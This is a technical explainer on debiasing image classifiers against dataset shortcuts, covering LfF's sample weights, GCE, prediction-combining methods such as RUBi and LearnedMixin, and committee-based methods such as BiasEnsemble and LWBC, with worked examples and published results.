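| 5 and 5 | First | 44.9% (22.3) | 74.9% (12.7) |
| 5 and 5 | Second | 17.3% (7.9) | 88.6% (9.5) |

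The deep branch's 1.9% accuracy on conflicting images is closer to the colour-only classifier's 0% than to random guessing. The branch stayed biased even when 20% of the training images were conflicting, scoring 3.2%. When the branches had equal depths, how they divided the task varied from run to run. Factors other than the size of the depth gap also matter. In another series, a six-layer shallow branch scored 80.4% on conflicting images when paired with a seven-layer branch, but only 69.6% when paired with an eight-layer one.

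Without GCE or sample weights, the complete method reached 85.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 74.0% for LfF. However, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned the branches extensively on a small unbiased validation set with shortcut labels. A user without such labels would have to guess suitable branch depths. One sentence in the paper's review of earlier work could also mislead readers, because it describes the shallow branch as capturing the bias, which contradicts the method and all the results.

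### Alternatives from 2025 and 2026

*EMO-Debias* (2025), a comparison of methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition, still uses GCE and adapts it to recordings that can carry several emotions at once. Other recent work avoids GCE. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) trains an ordinary network on biased batches and then, within each class, separates a chosen share of the samples, those with the lowest confidence, from the rest. This is simple, but the user has to set the share, and the network can still learn part of the task.

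Ciranni and colleagues address memorisation more directly by training the biased network without any real images. They train a diffusion model on the biased data and use it to generate 1,000 images per class. Because nearly all the real images are aligned, the generated ones are mostly aligned too. They train the biased network on the generated images with ordinary cross-entropy, then freeze its parameters and use its losses on the real images in place of those of f_B in LfF.

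With this change, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.6%, against 78.0% for LfF. On BAR, a set of action photographs whose test images show the actions in unusual places, accuracy was 72.8%, against 63.0% for LfF. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic images, because the new biased network also has a different architecture.

Ciranni and colleagues also used their biased network's errors to sort training images into aligned and conflicting, and report 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ, a set of faces in which gender is a shortcut for age. But 95% of the Waterbirds images and 99.5% of the BFFHQ images are aligned, so if the reported figures are plain accuracies, labelling every image as aligned would have scored higher. Training the generator on the 19,200 faces took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, and Ciranni and colleagues expect the generated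 images to be worse when the data set is very small.

All these methods require training a new classifier. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) offers a method for deployed models that nobody can retrain. The method finds shortcuts by examining the fixed model's gradients, without shortcut labels, and reduces the shortcuts' influence at prediction time. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Methods that retrain using shortcut labels reach 87% to 93% and 81% to 89% on the same data sets, so the paper presents its approach as a low-compute first step before deciding whether to retrain.

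## Weighting the samples and training the debiased network

LfF turns f_B's low losses on green 7s and high losses on red ones into sample weights for training f_D. Nam and colleagues call the weight a relative difficulty score and define it as

W = CE(f_B) / (CE(f_B) + CE(f_D)),

where CE(f_B) and CE(f_D) are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on the same sample. W lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when f_B's loss is much the smaller of the two, 0.5 when the losses are equal, and close to 1 when f_B's loss is much the larger.

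### One training step

Each step updates both networks on the same batch:

1. Draw a batch of training samples.
2. Update f_B using its GCE loss on the batch.
3. Compute both networks' cross-entropy losses on every sample in the batch, and from them W.
4. Multiply f_D's cross-entropy on each sample by W, add up the results and update f_D.

After the last step the practitioner discards f_B. Training takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary classifier, but making predictions costs no more.

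The weight uses f_B's cross-entropy, even though f_B is trained with GCE. With q = 0.7, GCE can't exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so using it in step 3 would make the conflicting samples' weights too low. For example, if f_B gives the correct label of a red 7 a probability of 0.01 and f_D's loss on it is 1.5, the correct weight is 0.75, but using GCE would give 0.48.

The program should also treat W as a constant when it computes f_D's gradient. The published algorithm doesn't state this, although Vandenhirtz and colleagues state it for the weight in their own method. W contains f_D's loss, so if the gradient flows through W, the derivative of W × CE(f_D) with respect to CE(f_D) is W² instead of W, which makes the weighting far more extreme than intended.

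### A batch of 100 images

In a hypothetical batch partway through training, 99 images are aligned and one is conflicting. On each aligned image, f_B has a loss of 0.02 and f_D has a loss of 0.5. On the conflicting image, f_B's loss is 4.6 and f_D's is 1.5.

| | Each aligned image | All 99 aligned images | The conflicting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight W | 0.02 / 0.52 ≈ 0.04 | 3.81 | 4.6 / 6.1 ≈ 0.75 |
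| f_D's loss without weights | 0.5 | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| f_D's loss times W | 0.019 | 1.90 | 1.13 |

The conflicting image's share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 17%, and its share of the loss rises from 3% to about 37%. The weights make one conflicting image count about as much as 20 aligned ones. This does not completely balance the two kinds of image, whereas the factor of 891 mentioned earlier would do so for Colored MNIST.

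If the gradient flowed through W, the conflicting image would have about 80% of the total weight, and f_D would train almost entirely on a few hundred images.

This depends on f_B's loss staying high on the conflicting image. In the next table, that loss is lower and the other three losses are unchanged.

| f_B's loss on the conflicting image | Its weight | Its share of total weight | Its share of weighted loss |
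|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (probability 0.01) | 0.75 | 17% | 37% |
| 0.7 (probability 0.5) | 0.32 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.1 (probability 0.9) | 0.06 | 2% | 5% |

In the last row, f_B has learned the digit's shape or memorised the image, and f_D trains almost as if the samples were unweighted. This would not be visible in f_D's training loss, which is another reason to evaluate f_B on the samples labelled for the earlier check.

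### Why the weight compares two losses

f_B's loss alone would already rank the images. Used directly as a weight, however, it would give the conflicting image 230 times the weight of an aligned one, or 70% of the total, and it has no upper limit. A designer would have to add a cap or an exponent and then choose its value. Nam and colleagues wanted a rule without any such setting, and dividing by the sum of the two losses provides one.

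The comparison also makes the weights depend on f_D's progress. Before training, both networks have a loss of about 2.3 on every image, so every weight is 0.5 and f_D starts by training on all images equally. Both networks start to learn colour, but GCE reduces the influence of the red 7s on f_B, whereas f_D's cross-entropy doesn't. f_B's loss on the red 7s therefore becomes larger than f_D's, and their weight rises above 0.5. The extra weight makes f_D rely less on colour. Its loss on green 7s then falls more slowly than f_B's, which lowers their weight and widens the gap between the two groups' weights. This fits the earlier ablation, in which LfF gained nothing on Colored MNIST when f_B also used cross-entropy.

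Counterintuitively, W rises as f_D improves on a sample, because CE(f_D) shrinks. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that W multiplies this shrinking loss, which balances the trend. The table shows this for fixed f_B losses of 0.02 on an aligned image and 4.6 on a conflicting one.

| f_D's loss | W, aligned | W × loss, aligned | W, conflicting | W × loss, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 1.53 |
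| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.019 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The weighted loss equals 1 / (1/CE(f_B) + 1/CE(f_D)), which is always smaller than either network's loss. So if f_B has a loss of 0.02 on an aligned image, the weighted loss for that image is below 0.02, however badly f_D classifies it.

This limit probably explains why LfF lowers accuracy on aligned images. On Colored MNIST with 99% alignment, LfF's unbiased accuracy of 74.0% and bias-conflicting accuracy of 74.2% imply that f_D classified only about 72% of the aligned images correctly, compared with nearly 100% for plain training. Reviewer 1 of the paper noticed a similar drop on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where accuracy on aligned images was only about 60%, and asked whether this was a trade-off for doing well on the conflicting ones. LfF makes the classifier considerably worse on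 data with the same mix of aligned and conflicting images as the training set.

Reviewer 4 asked why the method needs two networks, since a single network's confidence could supply the weights. A single network would give a red 7 a large weight only until it learned to classify that image, whether by learning the shape or by memorising the image. The weight would then fall to the level of a green 7's, whereas with a separate f_B the red 7 keeps its large weight.

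Comparing losses also gives a little protection against wrong labels. Suppose an annotator labelled a green 7 as a 3, and both networks have a loss of 4.6 on it. Its weight is 0.5, whereas a weight based on f_B alone would be high, as it is for conflicting images. But its weighted loss is still 2.3, twice that of the red 7 in the batch above. If f_D memorises the wrong label, the weight approaches 1.

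### What the formula leaves out

In practice, LfF doesn't compute W from the current losses. Nam and colleagues report in their appendix that they use an exponential moving average of each loss, with a decay of 0.7, to make training stable. In the usual form of such an average, the program stores one number per sample and network and updates it whenever the sample comes up:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × current loss.

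Suppose f_B's loss on the red 7 drops from 4.6 to 0.7 for a single epoch, perhaps because of a random crop. Using only the current losses would cut the sample's weight from 0.75 to 0.32. The average falls only to 3.43, which gives a weight of 0.70. Averaging also delays the response to lasting changes, since about half of the old value remains after two epochs. The data loader also has to return each sample's index so that the program can find the right averages.

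When both losses are close to zero, W depends on tiny differences between them. Losses of 0.0001 for f_B and 0.0003 for f_D give a weight of 0.25, and swapping them gives 0.75. This hardly affects f_D, because the weighted loss is smaller than either loss. If both losses round to exactly zero, however, W is zero divided by zero, and one undefined weight can ruin the update for the whole network. Adding a very small constant to the denominator prevents this.

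Vandenhirtz and colleagues say that LfF also divides each averaged loss by the largest one in the same class before computing W, a step missing from the published formula. This can change the weights substantially. Suppose all 100 images in the example are 7s and the red one has the largest loss under both networks. Both of its normalised losses are then 1, so its weight is 0.5, while the weight of each green 7 falls from 0.04 to about 0.013. The red 7's share of the total weight rises from 17% to 28%.

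The effect is larger late in training. If f_D's loss has fallen to 0.02 on the green 7s and 0.1 on the red one, the plain formula gives weights of 0.50 and 0.98, a ratio of only two to one. With normalisation, the weights are 0.02 and 0.50. But one extreme loss, such as one from a mislabelled image, rescales the weights of every other sample in its class. A program written from the formula alone may behave differently from the PyTorch code that Nam and colleagues released, so their code is the better starting point for reproducing the published results.

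### Published settings

Nam and colleagues used the Adam optimiser and batches of 256 images throughout. CelebA is the set of face photographs mentioned earlier, and BAR is the set of action photographs.

| Data set | Network | Learning rate | Epochs | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three hidden layers of 100 units | 0.001 | 100 | None |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.001 | 200 | Random crops and horizontal flips |
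| CelebA | ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.0001 | 50 | Horizontal flips |
| BAR | ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.0001 | 90 | Random crops and horizontal flips |

These runs differ greatly in their number of updates. Colored MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 100 epochs take about 23,000 updates. BAR has 1,941 training images, so 90 epochs take about 700.

With 99% alignment, a batch of 256 contains two or three conflicting images on average, and about one batch in thirteen contains none. Smaller batches would make f_D's updates more uneven, since much of the weighted loss comes from those few images.

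The weights in the example add up to 4.6 instead of 100, so f_D's gradients are much smaller than in plain training. Adam largely compensates for this by rescaling its updates, but plain stochastic gradient descent may need a higher learning rate for f_D, or a weighted loss divided by the sum of the weights.

### Combining predictions instead of weighting samples

Three methods from 2019 had already used a deliberately biased model to train a better one, but they combined the two models' predictions instead of weighting the samples. Reviewer 2 asked Nam and colleagues how their weighting rule compared with these methods, why it should work better, and whether it did.

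*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) deals with visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often ignore the picture and answer "yellow" for any banana. RUBi adds a branch that receives only the question and produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. During training, RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by this mask before computing the loss. For a yellow banana, the mask favours the right answer and the loss drops from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from the example. For a green banana, the mask favours the wrong answer and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. After training, RUBi removes the branch, as LfF does with f_B. On a test set in which the usual answers differ from those in training, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 47.1%.

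DRiFt, the method of He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, adds the two models' scores. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the word "not" is a shortcut for contradiction. A biased model first trains on incomplete input, such as the second sentence alone. With this model frozen, the main model trains so that the sum of both models' scores predicts the label. Adding scores before the softmax is the same as multiplying probabilities:

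p(class) ∝ p_B(class) × p_D(class).

Suppose 3s in the digit data are usually red, and f_B gives a red 7 a probability of 0.98 of being a 3 and 0.01 of being a 7. For the product to favour the 7, f_D has to give the 7 more than 98 times the probability it gives the 3. On a green 7, f_B's prediction is already nearly right, so f_D has little to add. He and colleagues show that the gradient on a sample is zero when the biased model predicts it perfectly, and equals the ordinary gradient when the biased model gives every class the same probability. They also found that training converged slowly, so they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, for twice as many epochs, and the other models for 80 epochs instead of 30. A cruder alternative, deleting every example that the biased model classified correctly, reduced accuracy on ordinary test data much more.

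Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) independently arrived at the same product in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* and found a weakness in it. They added an artificial shortcut word to sentence pairs, along with a second word that showed whether the shortcut could be trusted. When the shortcut was random, the model trained with the product gave the class indicated by the shortcut an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the shortcut would have given it 33%. The trained model had learned to cancel out the biased model's prediction, which is a mistake once the biased model is removed.

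LearnedMixin, their improved version, multiplies the biased model's log-probabilities by a factor g(x), which the main model learns for each input x. In the same experiment, g was about 1.9 where the shortcut was informative and zero where it was not, and the average probability was 34.5%. But the main model can set g to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. A penalty discourages this. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the penalty's strength on the test set.

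Their experiments also show a limitation of sample weights. In one data set, the shortcut word matched the correct class only 3% of the time, so it ruled out one of the three classes without showing which of the other two was right. The biased model gave the correct class a probability of about 50% on nearly every example. Weights of 1 − p_B, where p_B is that probability, were therefore almost equal and did not help much. LfF's weight has the same limitation because it uses only each network's probability for the correct class. Methods that multiply predictions use f_B's probabilities for all the classes and can correct for this kind of shortcut.

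### The test against RUBi

To answer the reviewer's question, Nam and colleagues replaced LfF's weights with RUBi's mask and kept the rest of the method. On Colored MNIST with 99% alignment, the version with the mask reached 52.41% unbiased accuracy, compared with 74.01% for LfF and 50.34% for plain training. At the three other alignment levels, from 95% to 99.5%, the mask improved on plain training by between 0.6 and 2.6 points. They concluded that weighting or resampling is generally more effective than changing the predictions directly.

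That conclusion is too broad for a test of one rule on one data set. Reviewer 2 welcomed the comparison but also wanted one with LearnedMixin, which has a simpler rule and performs well. The test didn't include DRiFt either.

Bahng and colleagues had tested RUBi and LearnedMixin on their digits with coloured backgrounds, and Mucsányi and colleagues reprint the results. At 99.5% alignment, RUBi reached an unbiased accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 78.2% for LearnedMixin and 72.1% for plain training. At 99% alignment, the figures were 93.6%, 88.3% and 89.1% respectively. On test digits with the usual background colours, LearnedMixin's accuracy was only 17.5% at 99.5% alignment and 33.6% at 99%, while RUBi's was close to 100%. The LearnedMixin network had probably learned to avoid whichever digit the colour suggested, much like the product model in the sentence experiment.

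Neither RUBi nor LearnedMixin helped on videos of human actions. On clips without the usual scenery, plain training scored 18.9%, RUBi 13.4% and LearnedMixin 11.4%. How well these rules work evidently depends heavily on the data and the biased model.

Weights may still suit LfF's biased network better than added scores, because GCE makes f_B extremely confident. If f_B gives the correct digit a probability of one in a million, a method that adds scores requires f_D to make up a difference of about 14 points on the logit scale, whereas W can never exceed 1. An experiment with LearnedMixin or DRiFt and a GCE-trained f_B would show whether this matters.

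### Focal-loss weighting

Vandenhirtz and colleagues kept sample weights but dropped the comparison of losses. Their weight is

(1 − p_B)^q,

where p_B is f_B's probability for the correct class and q is again 0.7. This is the factor from focal loss, but with f_B's probability in place of f_D's own. It mirrors the factor p^q by which GCE weights the samples for f_B, so a sample that counts for little in one network's training counts for a lot in the other's. With q = 1 it becomes the 1 − p_B that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline.

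They argue mainly that it is simpler. The weight already lies between 0 and 1 and can't become zero divided by zero, so it needs neither moving averages nor normalisation by class, which they say distort LfF's weights.

In the batch of 100 images, the focal weights are 0.06 for an aligned image and 0.99 for the conflicting one. The conflicting image gets 14% of the total weight, close to LfF's 17%. The two rules diverge once f_D has learned the aligned images. If its loss on them falls from 0.5 to 0.02 while its loss on the conflicting image stays at 1.5, LfF's formula without normalisation raises each aligned weight to 0.5, and the conflicting image's share drops below 2%. Under the focal rule, that share stays at 14% because the focal weights don't depend on f_D's losses.

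To compare the rules, the researchers trained the same model with each. Their model, Signal is Harder (SiH), also contains a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into two codes and learns to rebuild the image from them. One code is meant for the task and the other for the shortcut. The table gives unbiased accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Data set | Conflicting images in training | SiH with LfF's weight | SiH with focal weight |
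|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 84.1% (3.0) | 86.1% (1.8) |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 74.2% (3.2) | 80.0% (2.0) |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 64.2% (5.7) | 71.6% (2.5) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 51.3% (4.1) | 55.6% (1.5) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 31.6% (2.5) | 35.2% (1.2) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 24.6% (1.8) | 27.3% (2.0) |

The focal weight had the higher average in eleven of the twelve settings they tried, and its results usually varied less from run to run. This is better evidence than a comparison of separate methods, because only the weighting differs. It doesn't show that the focal weight would improve LfF, which has no autoencoder. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, their own run of LfF reached 39.4%, more than either version of SiH, and they attribute part of the difference to the autoencoder.

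Both rules can lower accuracy when conflicting images are common. When these images made up 20% of Colored MNIST, plain training reached 94.9% accuracy, SiH with the focal weight 85.2% and LfF 70.2%. When they are rare, the focal weight is a sensible first choice when writing the code from scratch, since it takes one line and needs no stored losses. But it depends on f_B as heavily as LfF's weight does. If f_B comes to give the correct label of a red 7 a probability of 0.9, the focal weight for that image falls to 0.2.

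## Using several biased networks

LfF takes all its sample weights from one biased network. If f_B has partly learned the task, or if a second run would have made different errors, f_D gets poor weights and nothing in the method corrects them. Some later methods therefore train several biased networks and combine their predictions. Others keep a single biased network but train it on synthetic images.

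### The weakness of a single network

Even with GCE, f_B learns part of the task. To measure how much this matters, *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* compared two versions of LfF on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, the face data set in which gender is a shortcut for age, each with 1% conflicting images. One version trained f_B with GCE as usual, and the other trained it with cross-entropy on explicit labels for the shortcut to approximate a fully biased network.

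The GCE network was more accurate on unbiased test data, which suggests it had learned something about shape or age. This brought the average weights of conflicting and aligned images closer together, and f_D was less accurate as a result. At the end of ordinary LfF training on BFFHQ, f_B classified 55.8% of the conflicting test faces correctly, although a network relying on gender alone would get all of them wrong. On Dogs & Cats, where fur colour is the shortcut, it classified 36.3% of the conflicting images correctly.

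The errors also vary from run to run. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, studied this on CelebA, with hair colour as the task and gender as the shortcut. They counted only blond men as conflicting samples, because networks rely less on the link between being male and not being blond. The share of blond men among the images a biased classifier got wrong changed considerably with the learning rate. Even at a fixed learning rate, it differed by up to four percentage points between runs with different random starting weights.

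Kim and colleagues judge a set of weights by its enrichment, which is the conflicting samples' share of the total weight divided by their share of the data. In the batch of 100 images described earlier, the one conflicting image was 1% of the data and had about 17% of the weight, so the enrichment was about 17. On CelebA, a committee of classifiers had higher enrichment than a single classifier.

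The variation arises partly because a shortcut such as gender consists of many visible features. The BiasEnsemble paper compared five networks trained on BFFHQ from different starting weights and marked the image regions that most influenced each network's predictions. These regions covered 98% of the lip area and 5% of the eyebrows in one network, but 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows in another.

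A network that relies on lips might classify an older woman with short hair and lipstick as young, and this error would show that her image conflicts with the shortcut. But a network that relies on hair might classify her as old, so her image would be treated as aligned with it.

### Filtering f_B's training data by vote

BiasEnsemble uses several such networks to clean the data on which f_B trains:

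1. Train five networks with GCE from different random starting weights, for 1,000 iterations each.
2. Let each network vote on every training image. It votes "aligned" if it gives the image's label a probability of at least 0.99, and "conflicting" otherwise.
3. Keep the images with at least three votes for "aligned".
4. Train f_B on these images only and f_D on all images, using LfF's weights.

Suppose the five networks give the correct label of a red 7 probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.995, 0.3 and 0.05. Only the third network votes "aligned", so f_B never trains on the image. If the third network had been the only one used, the image would have stayed in f_B's training set. f_B still has to classify the discarded images, because each image's weight in training f_D depends on f_B's loss on that image.

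In the main stage, both f_B and f_D use ordinary cross-entropy. Only the five voting networks use GCE. Using it there instead of cross-entropy improved results on BFFHQ by about four points.

The vote adds 5,000 iterations to the 50,000 that LfF takes, and the five networks can train one after another in the same memory. The extra training time doesn't explain the improvement. On Colored MNIST, 5,000 more iterations of LfF raised accuracy only from 76.8% to 77.0%, whereas LfF with the filter reached 81.2%.

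### How much removal helps

In a controlled test of what a filter has to achieve, the researchers used shortcut labels to remove chosen shares of images from f_B's training data, then trained f_B with cross-entropy. The table gives the resulting accuracy of f_D. The BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats test sets contain only conflicting images, so their scores are bias-conflicting accuracies.

| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
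|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

Without GCE, removing four fifths of the conflicting images from f_B's data raised accuracy on Colored MNIST by 23 points. Also removing four fifths of the aligned images undid most of the gain. In the last row, conflicting images make up 1% of f_B's data, as in the first row, and accuracy is only five to eight points higher. The ratio of conflicting to aligned images therefore seems to matter more than the number of conflicting images, and a filter that discards many aligned images loses most of its benefit.

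The next table shows how close the actual filter comes with one voting network and with five. Standard deviations over five runs are in brackets.

| Data set | Voting networks | Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Accuracy of f_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1 | 84.10% (11.01) | 4.64% (0.79) | 79.51% (1.56) |
| Colored MNIST | 5 | 99.96% (0.03) | 1.42% (0.78) | 81.17% (0.68) |
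| BFFHQ | 1 | 84.51% (4.34) | 24.47% (4.63) | 71.52% (2.68) |
| BFFHQ | 5 | 92.22% (0.26) | 24.37% (3.07) | 75.08% (2.29) |
| Dogs & Cats | 1 | 85.89% (2.61) | 12.00% (6.25) | 76.98% (6.63) |
| Dogs & Cats | 5 | 88.60% (1.02) | 9.50% (3.75) | 81.52% (1.13) |

LfF scored 76.8%, 69.2% and 71.7% on the three data sets without a filter, and even one voting network improved on these scores. On BFFHQ, five networks removed no more conflicting faces than one did, but they kept more of the aligned ones, and accuracy rose by 3.6 points. Voting also made the results more repeatable, most clearly on Dogs & Cats.

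The filter was less effective on BAR, where 51.42% of the conflicting photographs remained after filtering. This version of BAR has only 14 conflicting training images, so about seven were left. About seven were also left in Colored MNIST, but among some 54,500 aligned images instead of about 1,700. The BAR networks started from pretrained weights, which may have let them recognise some actions within 1,000 iterations.

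*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* lists these surviving images as a limitation, and its test of a stricter vote shows that they are hard to remove. According to the paper, the stricter vote discards an image only if all five networks classify it as conflicting. That rule would keep more images than a majority vote, but the reported figures show fewer. They fit the opposite rule, which keeps an image only if all five networks classify it as aligned. On BFFHQ, the stricter vote kept just 2.3% of the conflicting faces, but it also kept only 57.5% of the aligned ones, and accuracy dropped to 70.0%.

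The exact probability threshold matters less. The filter outperformed LfF on all four data sets with thresholds from 0.9 to 0.999. However, the paper reports the best test accuracy that each run reached, so its scores for all methods are higher than a practitioner should expect.

### Why averaging is not enough

A simpler idea is to train five GCE networks alongside f_D for the whole run and average their probabilities before computing W. On Colored MNIST, this reached only 66.7%, ten points below LfF with a single biased network. On BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats, averaging made almost no difference. All five networks train on the conflicting images and gradually learn the task, so averaging their probabilities can't correct this shared fault.

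Averaging the probabilities may make this worse. Suppose four networks give the correct label of a red 7 a probability of 0.01, and the fifth, which has memorised the image, gives it 0.9. The average is 0.188, so the loss is 1.67 instead of 4.6. If f_D's loss is 1.5, the image's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.53 because of one network. One network couldn't have this effect in a majority vote.

The researchers also tried a softer filter, which keeps every image but weights it in f_B's training by its share of "aligned" votes. The softer filter reached 80.6% on Colored MNIST and 73.4% on BFFHQ, slightly below the hard filter.

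### A committee that sets the weights

Kim and colleagues' method, LWBC (learning with biased committee), uses votes directly as sample weights. It first trains a ResNet-18 on the images without their class labels, using BYOL, which trains a network to produce similar outputs for differently altered versions of the same image. LWBC then freezes the network and uses its outputs as features. Because this stage doesn't use class labels, it can't strengthen a shortcut in the features just because the shortcut predicts the class.

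The committee consists of two-layer classifiers on top of these features. Kim and colleagues used 40 of them for CelebA and 30 for each of the other data sets. Each classifier trains on its own random subset of the training images, with 300 images for CelebA and 10 for BAR. If 1% of the images conflict with the shortcut, about nine in ten subsets of ten images contain no conflicting image, so most of the committee learns the shortcut.

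After the committee has trained for three to five epochs, LWBC starts to train f_D, giving each image the weight

w = 1 / (c + 0.02),

where c is the fraction of the committee that classifies the image correctly. With 40 classifiers, the weights are as follows.

| Classifiers that are right | c | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 8.33 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |

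The weight changes slowly when many classifiers are correct and steeply when few are. A single correct classifier reduces it from 50 to 22. The constant 0.02 prevents division by zero and limits the largest weight to 51 times the smallest. If all the classifiers in the committee are correct on 99 images in a batch and none is correct on the one remaining image, that image has 34% of the total weight, about twice its share in the earlier example with LfF.

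The weights depend only on whether the committee's predictions are right or wrong, so the extreme confidence that GCE produces is unnecessary, and the committee is trained with ordinary cross-entropy. But most of the committee will probably get a mislabelled image wrong, so that image also receives a large weight.

### Feedback from f_D to the committee

In LfF, the biased network learns nothing from f_D. LWBC trains its committee to imitate f_D's predictions, a technique called distillation. Each classifier continues to learn the true labels of its own subset. On all other images, it learns to match f_D's probabilities, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence measuring the difference. For CelebA, the labels count for 40% of a classifier's loss and the imitation for 60%.

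Suppose f_D learns to recognise a particular red 7. Through distillation, more committee members also learn to classify it correctly, so the image's weight falls and the images that f_D still misclassifies count for more. In LfF, by contrast, the red 7 keeps its large weight. Kim and colleagues argue that the committee remains biased enough because each classifier still trains on the labels of its own subset. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes, the committee's accuracy on unbiased data rose along with f_D's. Without distillation, the committee's accuracy stayed level or fell.

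Kim and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on CelebA to see how much each of these parts contributes. All rows use the same frozen features, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| How f_D was trained | Distillation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 38.5% (4.1) |
| Weights from one classifier, all training images | No | 64.1% (2.4) |
| Weights from one classifier, a random subset | No | 72.7% (11.7) |
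| Weights from one classifier, a random subset | Yes | 77.9% (3.1) |
| Weights from 40 classifiers, random subsets | No | 81.3% (2.3) |
| Weights from 40 classifiers, random subsets | Yes | 85.5% (1.4) |

The main paper lists only four results, 38.5%, 64.1%, 81.3% and 85.5%, so the committee appears to add 17 points. Extra rows in the supplement show that half of this gain comes from training on a random subset of the images instead of all of them. A single classifier with distillation came within four points of 40 classifiers without it. Using more classifiers mainly improved stability, reducing the standard deviation from 11.7 to 2.3 points. Accuracy rose with the size of the committee up to about 40 classifiers and changed little beyond that.

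The choice of frozen features matters about as much. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the complete method reached 76.6%, so skipping the self-supervised training loses about nine points. The method averaged 61.1%, with a standard deviation of 24.4 points, when the features came from a network trained on CelebA's own class labels, probably because those features already favoured the shortcut.

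Kim and colleagues acknowledge that self-supervised training usually takes longer than supervised training and that the random subsets cause noticeable fluctuation on CelebA. Tuning is another drawback. For CelebA, they searched over the learning rate, committee size, subset size and three other settings, and chose them by accuracy on conflicting validation images, which requires shortcut labels.

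### A biased council for medical images

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* against giving conflicting samples too much weight. If a task has two classes and the shortcut has two values, every conflicting image has the opposite label to the one the shortcut suggests. A network trained almost entirely on such images could learn the shortcut in reverse. It would then classify X-rays as healthy because they came from the hospital with most of the pneumonia cases.

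Their method, Ada-ABC, trains a biased network with several output layers, or heads. Each head learns from its own random subset with GCE, and the average of their probabilities for the correct class is p. (The printed formula adds up the probabilities without dividing by the number of heads.) Averaging had worked poorly in the BiasEnsemble tests, but Luo and colleagues found that using several heads generally helped. If r is f_D's probability for the correct class, f_D minimises

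p × (−ln r) + λ(1 − p) × (−ln(r(1 − p) + p(1 − r))).

f_D learns to agree with the council when the council is right, because the first term dominates, and to make the opposite prediction when the council is wrong, because the second term dominates. The setting λ controls the balance between the two terms.

Ada-ABC becomes a form of weighting if the council is fully biased, although Luo and colleagues present it as an alternative to weighting. In that case, p is 1 on aligned images and 0 on conflicting ones, so the loss is −ln r on aligned images and λ times −ln r on conflicting ones. This is cross-entropy with a weight of λ on every conflicting image. Luo and colleagues' theorem states that f_D learns the true feature in this case, but it uses λ = 1. That makes the two losses identical, so the theorem doesn't explain why Ada-ABC should do better than plain training.

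Luo and colleagues chose values of λ that fit this reading. In the pneumonia data, each class had 5,000 aligned cases and 50, 250 or 500 conflicting ones. Weights of 100, 20 and 10, respectively, would balance the two groups, and they chose 100, 10 and 5.

A large λ also requires an extremely confident council. With λ = 100 and p = 0.99, the loss on an aligned image is lowest at r = 0.50, so training pushes f_D to be undecided about an image that the council classifies well. With p = 0.999, the minimum is at r = 0.91. Across seven medical tasks, the chosen λ ranged from 0.1 to 300 and the number of heads from 2 to 128, so neither setting has an obvious default.

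### Synthetic images for the biased network

All these methods train their biased networks on real images. As described earlier, Ciranni and colleagues instead use images from a diffusion model, and they need relatively few. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.4% with 100 synthetic images, 90.0% with 200 and 91.6% with 2,000.

These results use LfF's weights, but Ciranni and colleagues also tested a two-stage version. It marks a real image as conflicting if f_B misclassifies it with a loss more than three standard deviations above the average. Group DRO then uses these marks in place of shortcut labels. On BFFHQ, this version classified 74.7% of the conflicting faces correctly, compared with 70.9% for the version with LfF's weights. Marking every misclassified image instead lowered the two-stage version's accuracy to 71.4%. On Waterbirds, the two versions differed by less than one point.

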